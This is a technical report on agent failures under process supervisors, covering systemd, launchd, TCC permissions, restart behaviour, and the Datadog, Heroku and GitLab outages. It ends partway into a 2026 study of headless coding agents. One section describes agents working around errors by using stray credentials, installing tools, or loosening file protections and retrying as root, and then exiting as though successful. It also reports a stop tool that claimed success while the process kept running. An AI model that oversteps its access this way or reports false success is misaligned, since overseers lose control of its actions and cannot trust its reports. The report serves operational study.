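# Agent failures that appear only under real process supervision

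## What changes when a supervisor starts the program

An AI agent is a language model together with a harness, the software that lets it act through tools over many steps. The model outputs a request for an action, such as reading a file or running a command. If the user's permissions allow it, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the session's history and passes the full history back to the model. Developers usually try an agent out in a terminal window, where they type a task and watch. If the agent proves useful, someone eventually wants it to run every night or all day with nobody watching, which means another program has to start it.

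A supervisor is a program that starts, limits, restarts and stops other programs. An agent that worked well in the terminal can fail under one, even with the same model, code and instructions. This report uses "process supervision" in this operating-system sense, not for the machine-learning training method that rewards the steps of a model's reasoning.

A process is one running instance of a program, with its own memory and settings inherited from whatever started it. A daemon is a process that runs in the background with no terminal or user attached. On most Linux machines the supervisor is systemd, and on a Mac it is launchd. The much older cron only starts commands at set times. Kubernetes manages containers across many machines. Containers are isolated sets of processes with their own files, network and resource limits. In Apple's *Daemons and Agents*, a technical note with examples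 from Mac OS X 10.5, an "agent" is any background program that works on behalf of one user, so a "launchd agent" may have nothing to do with AI.

Four conditions can change when a supervisor, rather than a person, runs a process. The environment condition covers the variables, paths, software versions, network and resource limits the process runs with. The permission condition covers what the process is allowed to access and with whose credentials. The lifecycle condition covers how and when it starts, idles, restarts or dies. The persistence condition covers which of its state survives a restart, a long session or a pause.

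### Environment: the short path

When someone types a tool's name, the shell searches the directories listed in the PATH variable and runs the first match. On a developer's Mac, start-up files such as `.zshrc` add directories to that list, but launchd doesn't read those files. According to *Control environment and output*, Copes's lesson on scheduling jobs with launchd, a job's PATH contains only `/usr/bin:/bin:/usr/sbin:/sbin`. Homebrew, a popular installer for developer tools, puts its programs in `/opt/homebrew/bin` on current Macs, so a job that calls one of them by name alone won't find it.

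The developer lucaspin had a script that shut down a rented Amazon server and removed it from its group. A launchd daemon called the script as the daemon exited. The script needed `aws`, Amazon's command-line tool, which was in `/usr/local/bin`. The shell printed "aws: command not found" and the script exited with code 127, the conventional code for a missing command. The same script worked on Linux because systemd includes `/usr/local/bin` in the path it gives to services, while launchd does not. lucaspin then added the directory to the path inside the script.

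Other settings go missing in the same way. Atlassian's *Incorrect environment variables when running remote agent on macOS* (2025) describes a problem with Bamboo, a system that builds and tests software. After customers install Bamboo's build worker as a Mac daemon, builds start to fail because the worker no longer picks up PATH or the variable that locates Java. cron provides an even sparser environment. Its path is only `/usr/bin:/bin`, according to *crontab(5) linux man page*, and it runs commands with the basic shell `/bin/sh` unless the schedule file names another, according to Vixie's *crontab(5)* (2012).

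A program can also run more slowly under a supervisor. According to *launchd.plist*, Apple's manual page for launchd's configuration files, launchd applies light resource limits to a job that doesn't declare its type, throttling its processor and disk use. A time limit that a developer tuned while running the program in a terminal may therefore be too short.

### Permission: the same program, refused

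macOS guards folders such as Documents, Desktop and Downloads with a system named Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) describes the steps. A program asks to list a folder or to open a file for reading. The request goes to a sandbox service, which queries TCC. TCC looks in its database of approvals, checks the program's signature and other properties, and returns an approval or a denial.

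A command-line tool has no windows in which to request consent, so macOS traces it back to the graphical app responsible for it, and TCC looks up that app's approval. For a tool run in Terminal, that app is Terminal. Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* demonstrates this with a tiny program that only tries to open the user's calendar folder. When the program is opened from the Finder, the consent dialog names the program itself, but when it is started from the terminal app iTerm, the dialog names iTerm as the app requesting access to the calendar.

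A developer who gave Terminal access to the whole disk also gave it to every command typed there, including any AI agent. When launchd starts the agent, macOS no longer traces it back to Terminal, so the approval no longer applies. The agent can't always ask for a new one, either. An engineer in Apple's developer support, who signs as Quinn, explains in a post under the *App Sandbox* tag on Apple's forum that the prompts for files and folders appear only in a graphical login session. Elsewhere, macOS relies on existing approvals and refuses access where there are none. Even root, the administrator account, is subject to the same checks.

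Developers have been running into this for years. In the forum thread *daemons are unable to access files or folders*, a developer describes a root daemon that ran fine from a terminal but otherwise got "Operation not permitted", even after receiving Full Disk Access. The launchd configuration pointed to a small shell script that prepared the path and then started the daemon, and the errors stopped once the developer gave Full Disk Access to `/bin/sh` itself. This fix is risky because macOS can't distinguish an interpreter's file operations from those of the script it runs, so any other shell script can then use the same privilege. A later poster reports a root daemon that could not read a disk array, although the same program could read it when run from the shell prompt. These are users' own diagnoses, but they fit the mechanism that Apple describes.

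Approvals for daemons are also coarser. Terminal can have access to Documents alone, but a daemon normally gets Full Disk Access or nothing, according to The Eclectic Light Company. Full Disk Access may itself be hard to grant. *macOS 15 (Sequoia): Endpoint Security client runs by hand, but LaunchDaemon fails* reports finding no supported way to give it to a system daemon on Macs outside corporate device management. The restriction covers only reading. Writing to a protected folder needs only ordinary file permissions, so a daemon could save a report in Documents and then be unable to read it back.

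Running the daemon under the user's own account doesn't solve the problem either. The developer of a video surveillance program tried this in *Local Network permission prompt for daemon on macOS 15*. The program worked from the terminal, but as a launchd service under the same account it lost part of its local network traffic. As root it regained the network but lost access to the cameras and microphones. Quinn answered that a root daemon gets local network access without a prompt, a launchd agent gets a prompt, and a daemon "pretending to be a user" is not a supported configuration. The developer objected that no manual mentions this. The complaint has some merit, since the *launchd.plist* entry describes the setting only as choosing the user to run the job as, although Apple had written long before that two processes with the same user ID need not have the same capabilities.

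### Lifecycle: signals, restarts and process number 1

A person running a program in a terminal can stop it with Ctrl-C and see whether it has stopped. A supervisor stops a program with signals, short numbered notifications that the operating system delivers to a process. SIGTERM is a request to exit, which the program can catch so that it saves its work first. SIGKILL ends the process immediately and can't be caught. A supervisor usually sends SIGTERM, waits for a grace period, then sends SIGKILL. A single model call or test run can easily outlast a 30-second grace period, so an agent that finishes its current step before it checks for signals may never reach its clean-up code. If a container exceeds its memory limit, the kernel kills the process without sending SIGTERM first.

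Restart rules differ a good deal between supervisors. The defaults below come from Arch Linux's copy of the systemd manual (*systemd.service*), *launchd.plist* and Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*.

| | systemd | launchd | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts a program that exits | No | No | Yes |
| Delay once restarts are on | 0.1 seconds | At least 10 seconds between starts | None at first, then 10 seconds, doubling up to 5 minutes |
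| Grace period before SIGKILL | Set in systemd's general configuration | System-defined | 30 seconds |

For long-running services, the systemd manual recommends the setting `on-failure`, which restarts a program after a crash, an error code or a timeout. It doesn't restart a program that exits with code 0, which means success, so an agent that gives up, logs the problem and exits normally will stay down. With the default service type, systemd counts a service as started once it has created the new process, before it has run the program file, so the start command reports success even if the file doesn't exist. Restarts have large consequences when they happen on many machines at once, as the monitoring company Datadog found in March 2023.

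Health checks are meant to catch a program that is still running but no longer working. systemd has a watchdog, off by default, that terminates a program if it fails to send a keep-alive message at set intervals. Kubernetes can probe a container by running a command in it or by contacting it over the network, and it kills a container that fails its liveness probe. With no probe, Kubernetes treats the container as alive. The simplest network probe only tests whether a port is open, and it passes even if the program closes the connection immediately. An agent that has been repeating the same useless command for six hours would pass such a check. A stricter check might fail an agent that is busy with a long tool call and get it killed partway through useful work.

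Agents start many other processes, such as test runs, local web servers and browsers, and the supervisor affects what happens to them when the agent stops. By default, systemd kills everything left in the service's control group, the kernel's record of which processes belong together. According to *systemd.kill(5)*, a setting that kills only the main process lets the others keep running as orphans while systemd considers the service stopped. An orphaned web server may still hold the port that the agent's next run needs. launchd also kills leftover processes, but only those in the job's process group, and a child process can move itself to a new group. In September 2026, a developer designing a supervised process tree asked on Apple's forum for a supported way to keep every descendant within the supervisor's reach, and the listing showed no replies.

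The first process to start on a Linux system is process 1, which has two special duties. On an ordinary machine, systemd performs both. In a container, they fall to whatever program the container starts first, which may well be the agent's harness or a small shell script around it.

First, the program must handle stop signals itself. Kubernetes sends its stop signal, normally SIGTERM, to process 1 in each container. Linux doesn't apply a signal's default action to process 1, except for SIGKILL and SIGSTOP sent from outside the container. If the program has no SIGTERM handler, the signal therefore does nothing, and SIGKILL follows when the grace period runs out. The same program started from a terminal would exit at once on SIGTERM, because it wouldn't be process 1. A shell script running as process 1 can produce the same result, because a shell doesn't normally pass SIGTERM on to the program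 it is waiting for.

The second duty is cleaning up finished child processes. When a process ends, the kernel keeps a small entry for it until its parent collects the exit code. If the parent has already exited, process 1 inherits the child and must collect the code instead. Few application programs include code for this, so a harness that runs thousands of commands over several days can accumulate dead entries until the container reaches its process limit, after which every new command fails to start. On a laptop, systemd or launchd does this job, so nobody would notice the omission.

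### Persistence: what a replaced container loses

Kubernetes groups containers into Pods and treats Pods as disposable. If a machine fails or runs short of resources, a controller creates a near-identical Pod instead of moving the old one, possibly on a different machine and possibly under the same name. Any temporary storage volume that belonged to the old Pod disappears with it. If a container restarts inside the same Pod, the volume survives, but anything the program wrote elsewhere in the container's own files is lost.

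An agent could lose the conversation so far, if the harness kept it only in memory, along with half-edited files, packages it installed and login tokens in its home directory. Some permissions disappear too. According to Apple, when a user of a sandboxed Mac app picks a file in the Open dialog, the access lasts only until that process ends, unless the app has stored a special bookmark.

The Kubernetes documentation recommends designing software to handle unannounced restarts, and warns that containers may occasionally run again even when they are configured not to. A web server handles this easily, but an agent whose instructions begin "email the customers on this list" may start the list over and email some customers twice.

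### One command, typed and then scheduled

Suppose a developer keeps project notes in a folder inside Documents and types this in Terminal, from that folder: `agent "Summarise the notes and open a ticket for anything overdue"`. It works. The developer then schedules it for two in the morning, either as a launchd agent on the Mac or, with a copy of the notes, through cron on a Linux server. Without further configuration, this is what the process finds:

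| | Typed in Terminal | launchd agent on the Mac | cron on Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Long, from the shell's start-up files | Four system directories | Two system directories |
| Home directory | The user's | The user's | The user's, from the password file |
| Working directory | The notes folder | The root of the disk | The home directory |
| Terminal | Yes, with a person at it | None | None |
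| Credentials | Keys from the start-up files, plus the keychain | The keychain only | Only what is on disk |
| Output | On screen, line by line | Discarded unless the job names a log file | By mail, after the run |

The Mac is asleep at two o'clock, when the job is due. cron would skip the run, but launchd starts a calendar job when the Mac next wakes and merges several missed runs into one. The job starts when the developer opens the lid at nine and fails immediately, because launchd looks for the bare name `agent` in the standard system directories, which don't include Homebrew's. The developer writes out the full path, but if the harness is a JavaScript program, as many are, it may fail again because its first line looks for the JavaScript runtime in the same directories.

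Once that is fixed, the model gets its first turn. It lists the current directory and sees `Applications`, `System` and `Users` instead of the notes. It then searches for them and finds Documents, and macOS shows a consent dialog because Terminal is no longer the responsible app. If nobody is there to answer it, the agent waits. If the developer had set up a system daemon instead, macOS would refuse access without showing a dialog.

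The harness then needs approval to open a ticket. In the terminal, it would print a question and the developer would press a key. A scheduled job has nobody to answer, and its standard input, the channel for typed text, is normally empty. On Linux, *systemd.exec* describes the equivalent setting for services, where every attempt to read immediately returns end-of-file. The harness could treat that as a no, as a crash or as its default answer, depending on code that the developer has probably never seen run. Even if the result is yes, the ticket system's access key is still missing, because the developer had set it in `.zshrc`.

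Many programs write to a terminal one line at a time but save up several kilobytes before writing to a file, so a healthy job's log can stay empty for minutes and the job can seem to have stopped. A SIGKILL destroys any output still waiting to be written, which is usually the part that would have explained the problem. Copes adds that launchd won't create missing parent folders for a log file, and without them the output is silently lost.

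Cron's handling of percent signs is a particular problem for natural-language instructions. In a crontab, an unescaped percent sign ends the command, and cron passes the rest of the line to the program as standard input. The instruction "List the disks that are over 90% full" therefore reaches the shell without its closing quotation mark, and the shell rejects the command.

Copes suggests having the job write its environment variables to a file and comparing them with those in the terminal. This simple check would catch the short path and the missing key, but not the consent dialog or the unanswered question, since neither is an environment variable.

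### Why an agent does not simply stop

None of these faults is new, and system administrators have dealt with most of them for decades. But an agent responds to them differently than a script does. A script has a fixed next step. When a command is missing, a script written to halt on errors exits with code 127, the supervisor records a failure, and somebody finds the cause, "command not found", in a log.

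An agent's harness passes the same message to the model as one more result, and the model chooses what to do next. It may stop and report the missing tool, or it may install a fresh copy, find an older version elsewhere on the disk, write a replacement in Python, or contact the service directly with another credential it has found. People often want an agent to work around problems like this. But the run then ends with exit code 0, so `on-failure` doesn't trigger a restart and Kubernetes marks the Pod "Succeeded". The short path shows up days later as an unexplained package, or as figures that don't match last month's because a different version of the tool produced them.

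Wrong conditions that produce no error are worse. A relative path in the wrong working directory may lead to an empty folder, and "there were no notes this week" is a believable summary. Misleading errors can lead an agent to try the wrong fixes. "Operation not permitted" looks like a reason to change a file's permissions or retry as root, but neither helps against TCC, so a persistent agent could loosen several protections and still be refused. The mechanism shows only that these failures are possible, and how often they happen will depend on the model, the harness and the instructions.

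The cause is hard to find because the natural first step is to run the command by hand in a terminal. Doing so restores the long path, the working directory, Terminal's approvals and a person to answer questions, so the agent works.

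## Infrastructure failures that appeared only on restart or on schedule: Datadog, Heroku and GitLab

Rebooting a machine can hide a fault, just as running a command by hand can. On 8 March 2023, more than 60% of the servers at Datadog, a monitoring company, lost their network connection within about an hour. The connection broke only when a particular background service restarted on a server that was already running, so any of these servers would have passed a connection test just after being created or rebooted.

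Datadog, Heroku and GitLab all published postmortems (reports on what went wrong and why) after comparable outages. None of the software involved was an AI agent, so no model was choosing the next step. That makes the effects of a restart or a schedule easier to isolate than in an agent.

### Datadog: a service that deleted other programs' rules

A Linux host can have several routing tables, each listing the network interface to use for each destination. Numbered rules determine which table applies to a packet, and the kernel tries the lowest-numbered rule first. On a fresh host, rule 0 covers packets addressed to the host itself, which the kernel should keep instead of sending on.

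Datadog ran its products in Kubernetes Pods and used a network plugin called Cilium to connect them. Cilium added rules for each Pod's address. It also removed rule 0 and put it back as rule 100, to make room for rules that had to come first. Bernaille (2023), in *2023-03-08 incident*, prints the list at each stage. This version leaves out three rules that matter less here:

| Rule | Effect | Fresh host | With Cilium running | After the restart |
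|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps packets addressed to the host | Present | Moved to 100 | Missing |
| 20 | Delivers packets to a Pod on this host | None yet | Present | Missing |
| 100 | Keeps packets addressed to the host | None yet | Present | Missing |
| 111 | Sends a Pod's packets out through the Pods' own interface | None yet | Present | Missing |
| 32766 | Uses the main table for everything else | Present | Present | Present |

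The restart in the last column was of systemd-networkd, the part of systemd that configures a host's network. In December 2020 the systemd developers changed it to delete every rule missing from its configuration files when it starts. Five months later they added a setting to turn the deletion off. According to the manual page *networkd.conf(5)*, the deletion is on by default and exempts only rules marked as the kernel's own. systemd-networkd therefore deleted Cilium's replacement for rule 0, though it would probably have kept the original.

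Without that rule, a host could still send packets, but when a reply came back, the only matching rule pointed to the main table. The kernel therefore sent the reply back out through the interface it had arrived on, and the cloud provider's network dropped it. On AWS and Azure, Pods' packets also left through the wrong interface because rule 111 was missing, and the provider dropped those too. Datadog's setup didn't need rule 0 to move, but according to Bernaille, Cilium had no option to leave it in place.

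### Why a staged rollout could not catch it

Datadog ran its hosts on Ubuntu Linux. Ubuntu 22.04 came with a newer version of systemd that deleted rules, unlike the version in Ubuntu 20.04. Datadog's engineers began testing 22.04 in June 2022 and started moving production hosts to it that November.

Datadog upgraded its hosts to Ubuntu 22.04 gradually. A typical change there goes first to experimental clusters, then to one staging cluster, a few more, and the rest of staging. In production, it starts with one cluster in the smallest region, then moves to a second cluster there, the rest of that region, and the other regions one at a time. Engineers wait between a week and a month after each step. By March 2023, more than 90% of hosts ran Ubuntu 22.04, and the new version had caused no routing problems.

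None of these steps could have revealed the fault, because networkd deletes rules only when it starts. On Datadog's hosts it started once, when the host was new and Cilium hadn't yet added any rules. A larger rollout repeated this harmless sequence on more hosts, and a longer wait only added time after networkd had started. Rebooting a host didn't reveal the fault either, because in a normal boot networkd always starts before Cilium's rules exist, as Lê-Quôc (2023) explains in *2023-03-08 Incident*.

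Datadog's usual way of updating software also kept the fault hidden. The company replaces old hosts with new ones instead of changing them in place. This generally makes updates safer and easier to undo, but it also meant that networkd hardly ever restarted on a working host. A slide in *The World Blew Up But We’re All Okay*, a conference talk by Datadog engineers Bernaille and de Vesine, reads "We never restart systemd / networkd".

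On 7 March 2023 Ubuntu published a security patch for systemd. The vulnerability was unrelated to routing, but installing the patch restarts all of systemd's components. Ubuntu had issued no such patch since at least the previous September, before Datadog's rollout began. Datadog didn't rely on Ubuntu's automatic updates, but it had never turned them off. By default, these updates install at a random minute between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC.

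Datadog's five regions ran on three cloud providers, with no direct network connections or shared control system between them, to prevent any single change from taking down all of them. But every region used the same operating system, with the same default update time. The unaffected hosts either ran an older version of Ubuntu or had not yet downloaded the patch.

Datadog's own update process would have avoided the outage without revealing the fault, because it would have installed the patch on new hosts, where starting networkd does no harm. The fault would then have stayed hidden until networkd was restarted for another reason and triggered the deletion, perhaps by an engineer trying to fix an unrelated network problem.

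A short test for this fault starts a host, waits until Cilium has set up some Pods, saves the output of `ip rule`, restarts networkd with `systemctl restart systemd-networkd`, and compares the rules. It then checks that the host and its Pods can still exchange traffic with other machines. Lê-Quôc writes that "no obvious test reproduces the exact sequence" apart from updating networkd on a running host. That is fair for the tests that most teams run, which install software and boot it. But the restart takes one command, and other people had already published the problem.

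In December 2021 a user of the systemd mailing list asked why some routes vanished when networkd restarted. Zhang (2021), in *throw routes are getting removed when networkd is restarted*, replied that by default networkd removes routes it doesn't manage. A bug report from April 2022, Launchpad's *unattended updates, missing routes* (2022), is even closer to Datadog's case. Its log shows an automatic Ubuntu update of systemd at 06:09:12 and networkd starting five seconds later. Routes that another program had installed were missing from the kernel, but that program still listed them as active, so a health check that queried it for its routes would have passed. The report expired without a fix.

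Restarting each background service in turn on a host under load, and checking the host's work after each restart, would eventually have reached networkd. This test wouldn't have required Datadog to find one bug report among thousands, which would be an unreasonable expectation. The same order (start, work, restart, check) applies to restart tests for agents.

After the outage, Datadog turned off the automatic updates, configured networkd to leave the rules alone, and searched its systems for similar update channels. Within days, the Cilium developers changed their plugin so that systemd could no longer remove the plugin's rules. As of June 2026, according to Pro Custodibus' *Missing Policy Routing Rules on Linux* (2026), networkd still deletes other programs' rules by default when it restarts. Ubuntu and other distributions don't all protect their users from this.

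### Automatic repair that destroyed data

All of Datadog's affected hosts had lost their network for the same reason, but the cloud providers responded differently. AWS regularly checks whether each rented machine is running and reachable. These checks are always on, according to AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group*. An Auto Scaling group is a set of machines that AWS keeps at a chosen size, so when a machine fails its checks, AWS terminates it and starts a new one. In US1, Datadog's region on AWS, this process terminated more than 8% of the hosts every ten minutes during the first hour. By 08:00 it had replaced about 60% of them, or tens of thousands of machines.

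Google Cloud and Azure automatically repair a machine if the hardware or virtualisation software beneath it fails, but by default they don't repair faults inside the machine's own operating system. Customers can turn on extra health checks for those faults. Datadog had relied on Kubernetes instead, and its disconnected hosts on those two clouds kept running.

Datadog's responders at first concluded that Google Cloud and Azure were in worse shape than AWS, an assessment Bernaille and de Vesine call "very wrong". The AWS response had looked better because web servers keep nothing important on their own disks, so the replacements were serving pages within minutes, while many of the same services were still down on the other two clouds.

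Datadog kept a large share of its databases, message queues and caches on temporary local disks, which are fast for their price. AWS discards the contents of these disks when it terminates a machine. The software kept copies on several hosts, which protects the data if a few hosts fail but not if more than half of them disappear in two hours. Hundreds of these systems lost data or lost their quorum, the minimum number of members that must agree before the system accepts a change.

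Engineers rebuilt most of the data from backups or by processing it again. Bernaille wrote in May 2023 that the data on local disks could always be reconstructed. *Failure is inevitable*, a later Datadog review by de Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski, reports that the company permanently lost a limited amount of customer data. Datadog had confirmed receiving some of that data when it existed only in memory or on one host's disk.

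The AWS health check was correct, since the hosts were unreachable, but replacing them was the wrong remedy. Replacement makes sense when a machine's hardware has broken, whereas here a reboot would have restored the rules and kept the disk. An agent can lose files on its container's disk in the same way if the container is replaced.

AWS customers can pause replacement with a setting, described in AWS's *How suspended processes affect other processes*, under which AWS still marks machines as unhealthy but leaves them running. It would have been hard to use in time. For the first hour, according to Bernaille and de Vesine, responders had no working theory of what had broken, and they took about five hours to trace the trigger to automatic updates. AWS had terminated around half of the region's hosts by the end of that first hour. A limit set in advance on replacements per hour might have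 saved many disks, but the web servers would have recovered more slowly.

Replacing hosts also created more work for other systems. A rebooted host already belongs to its Kubernetes cluster and rejoins it immediately, but a new one has to register first. In a June follow-up post with the same title, Bernaille (2023) describes the steps. The host requests a certificate from Vault, the program that issues Datadog's internal certificates, and Vault checks the host's identity with AWS. Once the host has joined the cluster, Cilium requests a network interface from AWS so that Pods can run on the host. With tens of thousands of hosts doing this at once, AWS began to reject requests.

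Three large clusters, which handled customers' metrics, got stuck in a loop. The Cilium component that requests interfaces tried to get one for every host that needed it. If any request failed, it started the whole pass again, and it could send requests as little as 10 milliseconds apart. A bug bypassed the limit on how many requests it could make. The component sent seven to eight thousand requests a minute, and AWS refused more than 99% of them.

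Meanwhile the autoscaler, a separate controller, detected thousands of Pods waiting for a host and created more hosts, which also needed interfaces, until each cluster reached its maximum of 6,000 hosts. Engineers broke the loop by turning the autoscaler off, deleting unusable hosts and asking AWS for a higher limit.

| | US1, on AWS | EU1, on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected hosts | Terminated and replaced | Still running, without a network |
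| Data on their local disks | Lost | Intact |
| Original capacity restored (UTC) | Mostly by 08:30, three large clusters by 15:15 | 12:05 |
| Further hosts blocked (UTC) | 14:30 to 19:00 | 14:18 to 18:00, then in three clusters until 00:45 |

US1 regained server capacity fairly quickly, with most of its clusters recovering more than three hours before EU1, partly because people had to restart EU1's hosts in a particular order. EU1 also hit limits of its own when Datadog added hosts to process the backlog, including a Google Cloud limit of 15,500 machines in one network group. Automatic replacement mainly harmed stored data and the three clusters in which retries led to more retries.

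Datadog already ran chaos tests, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds, but never on this scale. Lê-Quôc promised tests as disruptive as the outage. According to de Vesine and colleagues, Datadog now starts each test from a degraded state, such as too little capacity for all the traffic, whatever the cause. A useful test of automatic repair would disconnect a large share of the hosts in a test region, with realistic data on their disks, and let the repair run. Disconnecting one host would show only that replacement works.

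### Heroku: routes applied only at first boot

Heroku, a Salesforce company that hosts customers' applications, had a very similar outage on 10 June 2025. It lasted almost 24 hours. *Summary of Heroku June 10 Outage* (Heroku, 2025) traces it to an automatic operating system update that should have been off. The update restarted the networking service on Heroku's hosts, which relied on an old script that applied the correct routes only when a host first booted. Nothing reapplied the routes after the restart, so the dynos, the containers that run customers' applications, could no longer make outgoing connections.

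Datadog blamed a program that deleted rules, and Heroku blamed a script that failed to restore routes. Each outage probably required both a deletion and a failure to restore what was deleted. The kernel holds routes, so restarting a service doesn't by itself remove them. Something must have removed them from Heroku's hosts, but Heroku doesn't say what. Datadog's disconnected hosts on Google Cloud and Azure stayed disconnected until engineers rebooted them, so Cilium evidently didn't restore its rules.

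In the newsletter article *Why reliability is hard at scale*, Orosz (2025) argues that networkd also caused Heroku's outage. Heroku was running Ubuntu 22.04, and a new systemd patch for that version had come out the day before. Orosz also quotes a Kubernetes user whose Pods lost their routing rules after the same patch. The link to networkd is an inference, since Heroku's account mentions neither Ubuntu nor systemd, but the timing supports it, because the outage began at 06:00 UTC, the start of Ubuntu's default update window.

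A third company, OpenAI, had trouble within the same hour. At 06:36 UTC, a daily update restarted networkd on servers that ran its models. The restart caused a conflict with a networking program on those servers, and they lost all their routes. Error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for developers using OpenAI's API. OpenAI rebuilt the affected servers from fresh system images and did not restore everything until 22:00 UTC. Datadog had published a full explanation of the same mechanism more than two years earlier.

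The two explanations lead to different repairs. Datadog configured networkd to leave other programs' rules alone, which protects those rules only from networkd. Heroku later reported, in *Corrective Action Update for the Heroku June 10th Outage*, that it had stopped unattended updates and added start-up scripts for its networking services. If those scripts run on every start, a host can recover after a short gap, no matter what removed the routes.

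The post *networkd dispatcher loses d bus subscription on systemd networkd restart*, on the forum of the web server control panel DirectAdmin, describes a script that should restore a server's additional internet addresses whenever networkd restarts. The program that should trigger the script loses its connection to networkd during the restart, so the addresses stay missing. The poster checked a fix on 16 servers by restarting networkd and confirming that every address was back five seconds later.

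The same check would have exposed Heroku's fault if run on a host that already had working dynos. A test on a newly built host would have passed, because the old script worked at first boot. Heroku (2025) has since added long-running canaries, which are small applications run only to reveal faults, and automated tests of traffic between dynos. It also planned canaries for the dynos' network connections. A canary would have shortened the outage, but it can't detect a restart fault before a restart occurs.

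Heroku's engineers took a long time to find the cause. At 11:54 they identified the missing routes by comparing healthy hosts with unhealthy ones, at 13:11 they learned that the networking service had restarted, and at 13:42 they traced the restart to the update. In the meantime, a help page from Heroku (2025) advised customers to stop each dyno so that the platform would replace it, which might get an application working again. But according to Salesforce's longer report, which Orosz quotes, some recently restarted applications received incorrect routing rules. At the peak, this affected up to about 1% of applications on Heroku's shared platform.

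Automatic repair did less damage here than at Datadog. Heroku's systems switched about 5% of its high-availability databases and about 10% of the others to replacements, causing only small gaps in connectivity. Automatic repair needed more attention in another outage that October, which started with a database failure at Heroku's cloud provider. According to Heroku's *Incident review intermittent disruption of services on October 2025* (2025), staff had to restart control systems to fix problems left by internal database failovers and replacements. They turned automatic repair of the data services back on only during the recovery.

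Customers had trouble finding out that Heroku was down because its status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, and for a time the page appeared to show no active incidents. Explo, a Heroku customer, had its own monitoring, which recorded a trace of each request to its main service. Explo's *June 10th, 2025* (2025) puts the last successful trace at 06:47 UTC. No failed traces followed because the service that would have produced them was down, so an alarm based on error counts would not have gone off at any point that day.

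### GitLab: backups that failed every night

An absence of errors also misled GitLab, which runs a website where developers store and discuss code. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how it lost several hours of customers' data. Late that evening, an engineer was trying to repair the standby copy of the main database. The repair required an empty data directory on the standby server, but the engineer deleted the directory on the primary server by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

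The standby couldn't take over because the team had emptied it earlier in the repair, so the engineers turned to the daily backup. A scheduled job was supposed to export the database with `pg_dump`, a tool that comes with PostgreSQL, and upload the result to Amazon's storage service, but the engineers found nothing there.

The job had been running `pg_dump` 9.2 on GitLab's PostgreSQL 9.6 database, and `pg_dump` stops with an error when the major versions differ. GitLab's software package included the tools for both versions. It used the 9.6 tools if a version file in the database's data directory indicated 9.6, and the 9.2 tools otherwise.

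The backup job ran on an application server, which had no database and therefore no data directory or version file, so the package fell back to version 9.2. On the database server it would have selected 9.6, and an engineer who ran the backup there by hand would probably have seen it succeed. The result depended on the machine's environment, as it did for lucaspin's shutdown script with its short path.

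Nobody knew about the errors because the warning emails never arrived. GitLab had set cron to email the staff when a job failed. Its domain used DMARC, a standard that lets a domain's owner ask receiving mail servers to reject messages that fail authentication. GitLab had not set up DMARC for the emails from its scheduled jobs, so the receiving server rejected them. This fault was separate from the version mismatch that broke the backups, but working alerts would have led someone to the mismatch, which would have been easy to fix.

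GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed that its other backup methods were sufficient. Nobody had tested the backups regularly, because nobody was responsible for them. Most of the data survived only because an engineer had made a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier, for an unrelated test of database load. Without that snapshot, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. GitLab still lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, and copying the snapshot back from slow disks took around 18 hours.

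Another fault that evening appeared only on restart. While repairing the standby, the engineers raised PostgreSQL's limit on replication connections from 3 to 32. The change required a restart, and PostgreSQL refused to start because it needed too many semaphores, which the operating system supplies in limited numbers for coordinating processes. The main cause was a different setting, the maximum number of ordinary connections, which had been at 8,000 for almost a year without causing trouble. Lowering it to 2,000 let the database start. Even a process that has run for a year may fail to restart if its settings have changed since it last started.

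Exposing the backup fault would have required letting the scheduler run the job on the application server and then restoring the result into an empty database. Checking for a new file might not have been enough, because GitLab (2017) mentioned in an earlier report on the outage that the backups appeared to be producing files only a few bytes in size. A test that restored the backup and queried a few recent records would have failed on the first day.

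The email fault needs its own test, in which someone makes the job fail on purpose and confirms that a person receives the warning. But a job that never starts can't send a failure email, and scheduled agent tasks have failed to start. A separate machine can catch this by checking the age and size of the newest backup and raising an alarm if the backup is too old or too small. That alarm doesn't depend on the job, its server or its email.

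GitLab planned most of this afterwards. Its list of improvements included monitoring for backups, automated tests of restoring them, and a named owner for the safety of its data. It also put up a public page showing the state of the backups. When the postmortem came out ten days after the outage, the page showed that the latest backup was three days old, because GitLab had paused the backup job while it rebuilt its standby servers.

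`pg_dump` at least stopped with an error. An agent that worked around the version mismatch might have produced an incomplete backup that looked valid every night, and no one would have found out what was missing until they restored it.

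## Three coding agents run without a terminal: stopping, resuming and memory limits

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how three widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, stop tasks, resume sessions and handle memory. The agents ran headless, with the task on the command line and nobody to answer questions. In one experiment, Claude Code's stop command reported success while the process it should have stopped kept running.

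### How the tests worked

Every run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. A local relay connected each agent to the same model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, so differences between the agents came from their harnesses or from chance. The researchers pinned the versions (Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0) and tested each permission mode separately. A run had up to three stages: the agent wrote a file, the session resumed, and the agent read the file back. The researchers then inspected the container's process table, its files and the saved session.

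In scripted runs, a script replaced the model and issued the harness's own tool calls. These runs show what a harness does with a given request, but not whether a model would make that request. In real-model runs, gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times. The stop experiment used five scripted runs for each agent.

The researchers judged every result by the state of the container, not by what a tool printed. One tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused to run. The paper lists several other mistakes that produced false results until the researchers corrected them. When they looked for the newest process, they found the agent's own commands instead of the target, so it works better to identify the target by a marker in its command line. When they scanned after the agent had exited, they missed processes that it cleans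 up as it exits. When they searched for tools with "kill" in their names, they also matched `activate_skill`.

The experiments ran the agents only in headless mode, so the results show how the agents behave in that mode but not whether they behave worse than in a terminal.

### A stop that left the process running

When an agent runs a long command in the background, such as a web server, the harness gives the task an id that the model can later use to check on the task or stop it. Claude Code's tool for stopping tasks is TaskStop. In all five runs, TaskStop reported success and deleted the task from its table, but the process kept running, with process 1 as its new parent.

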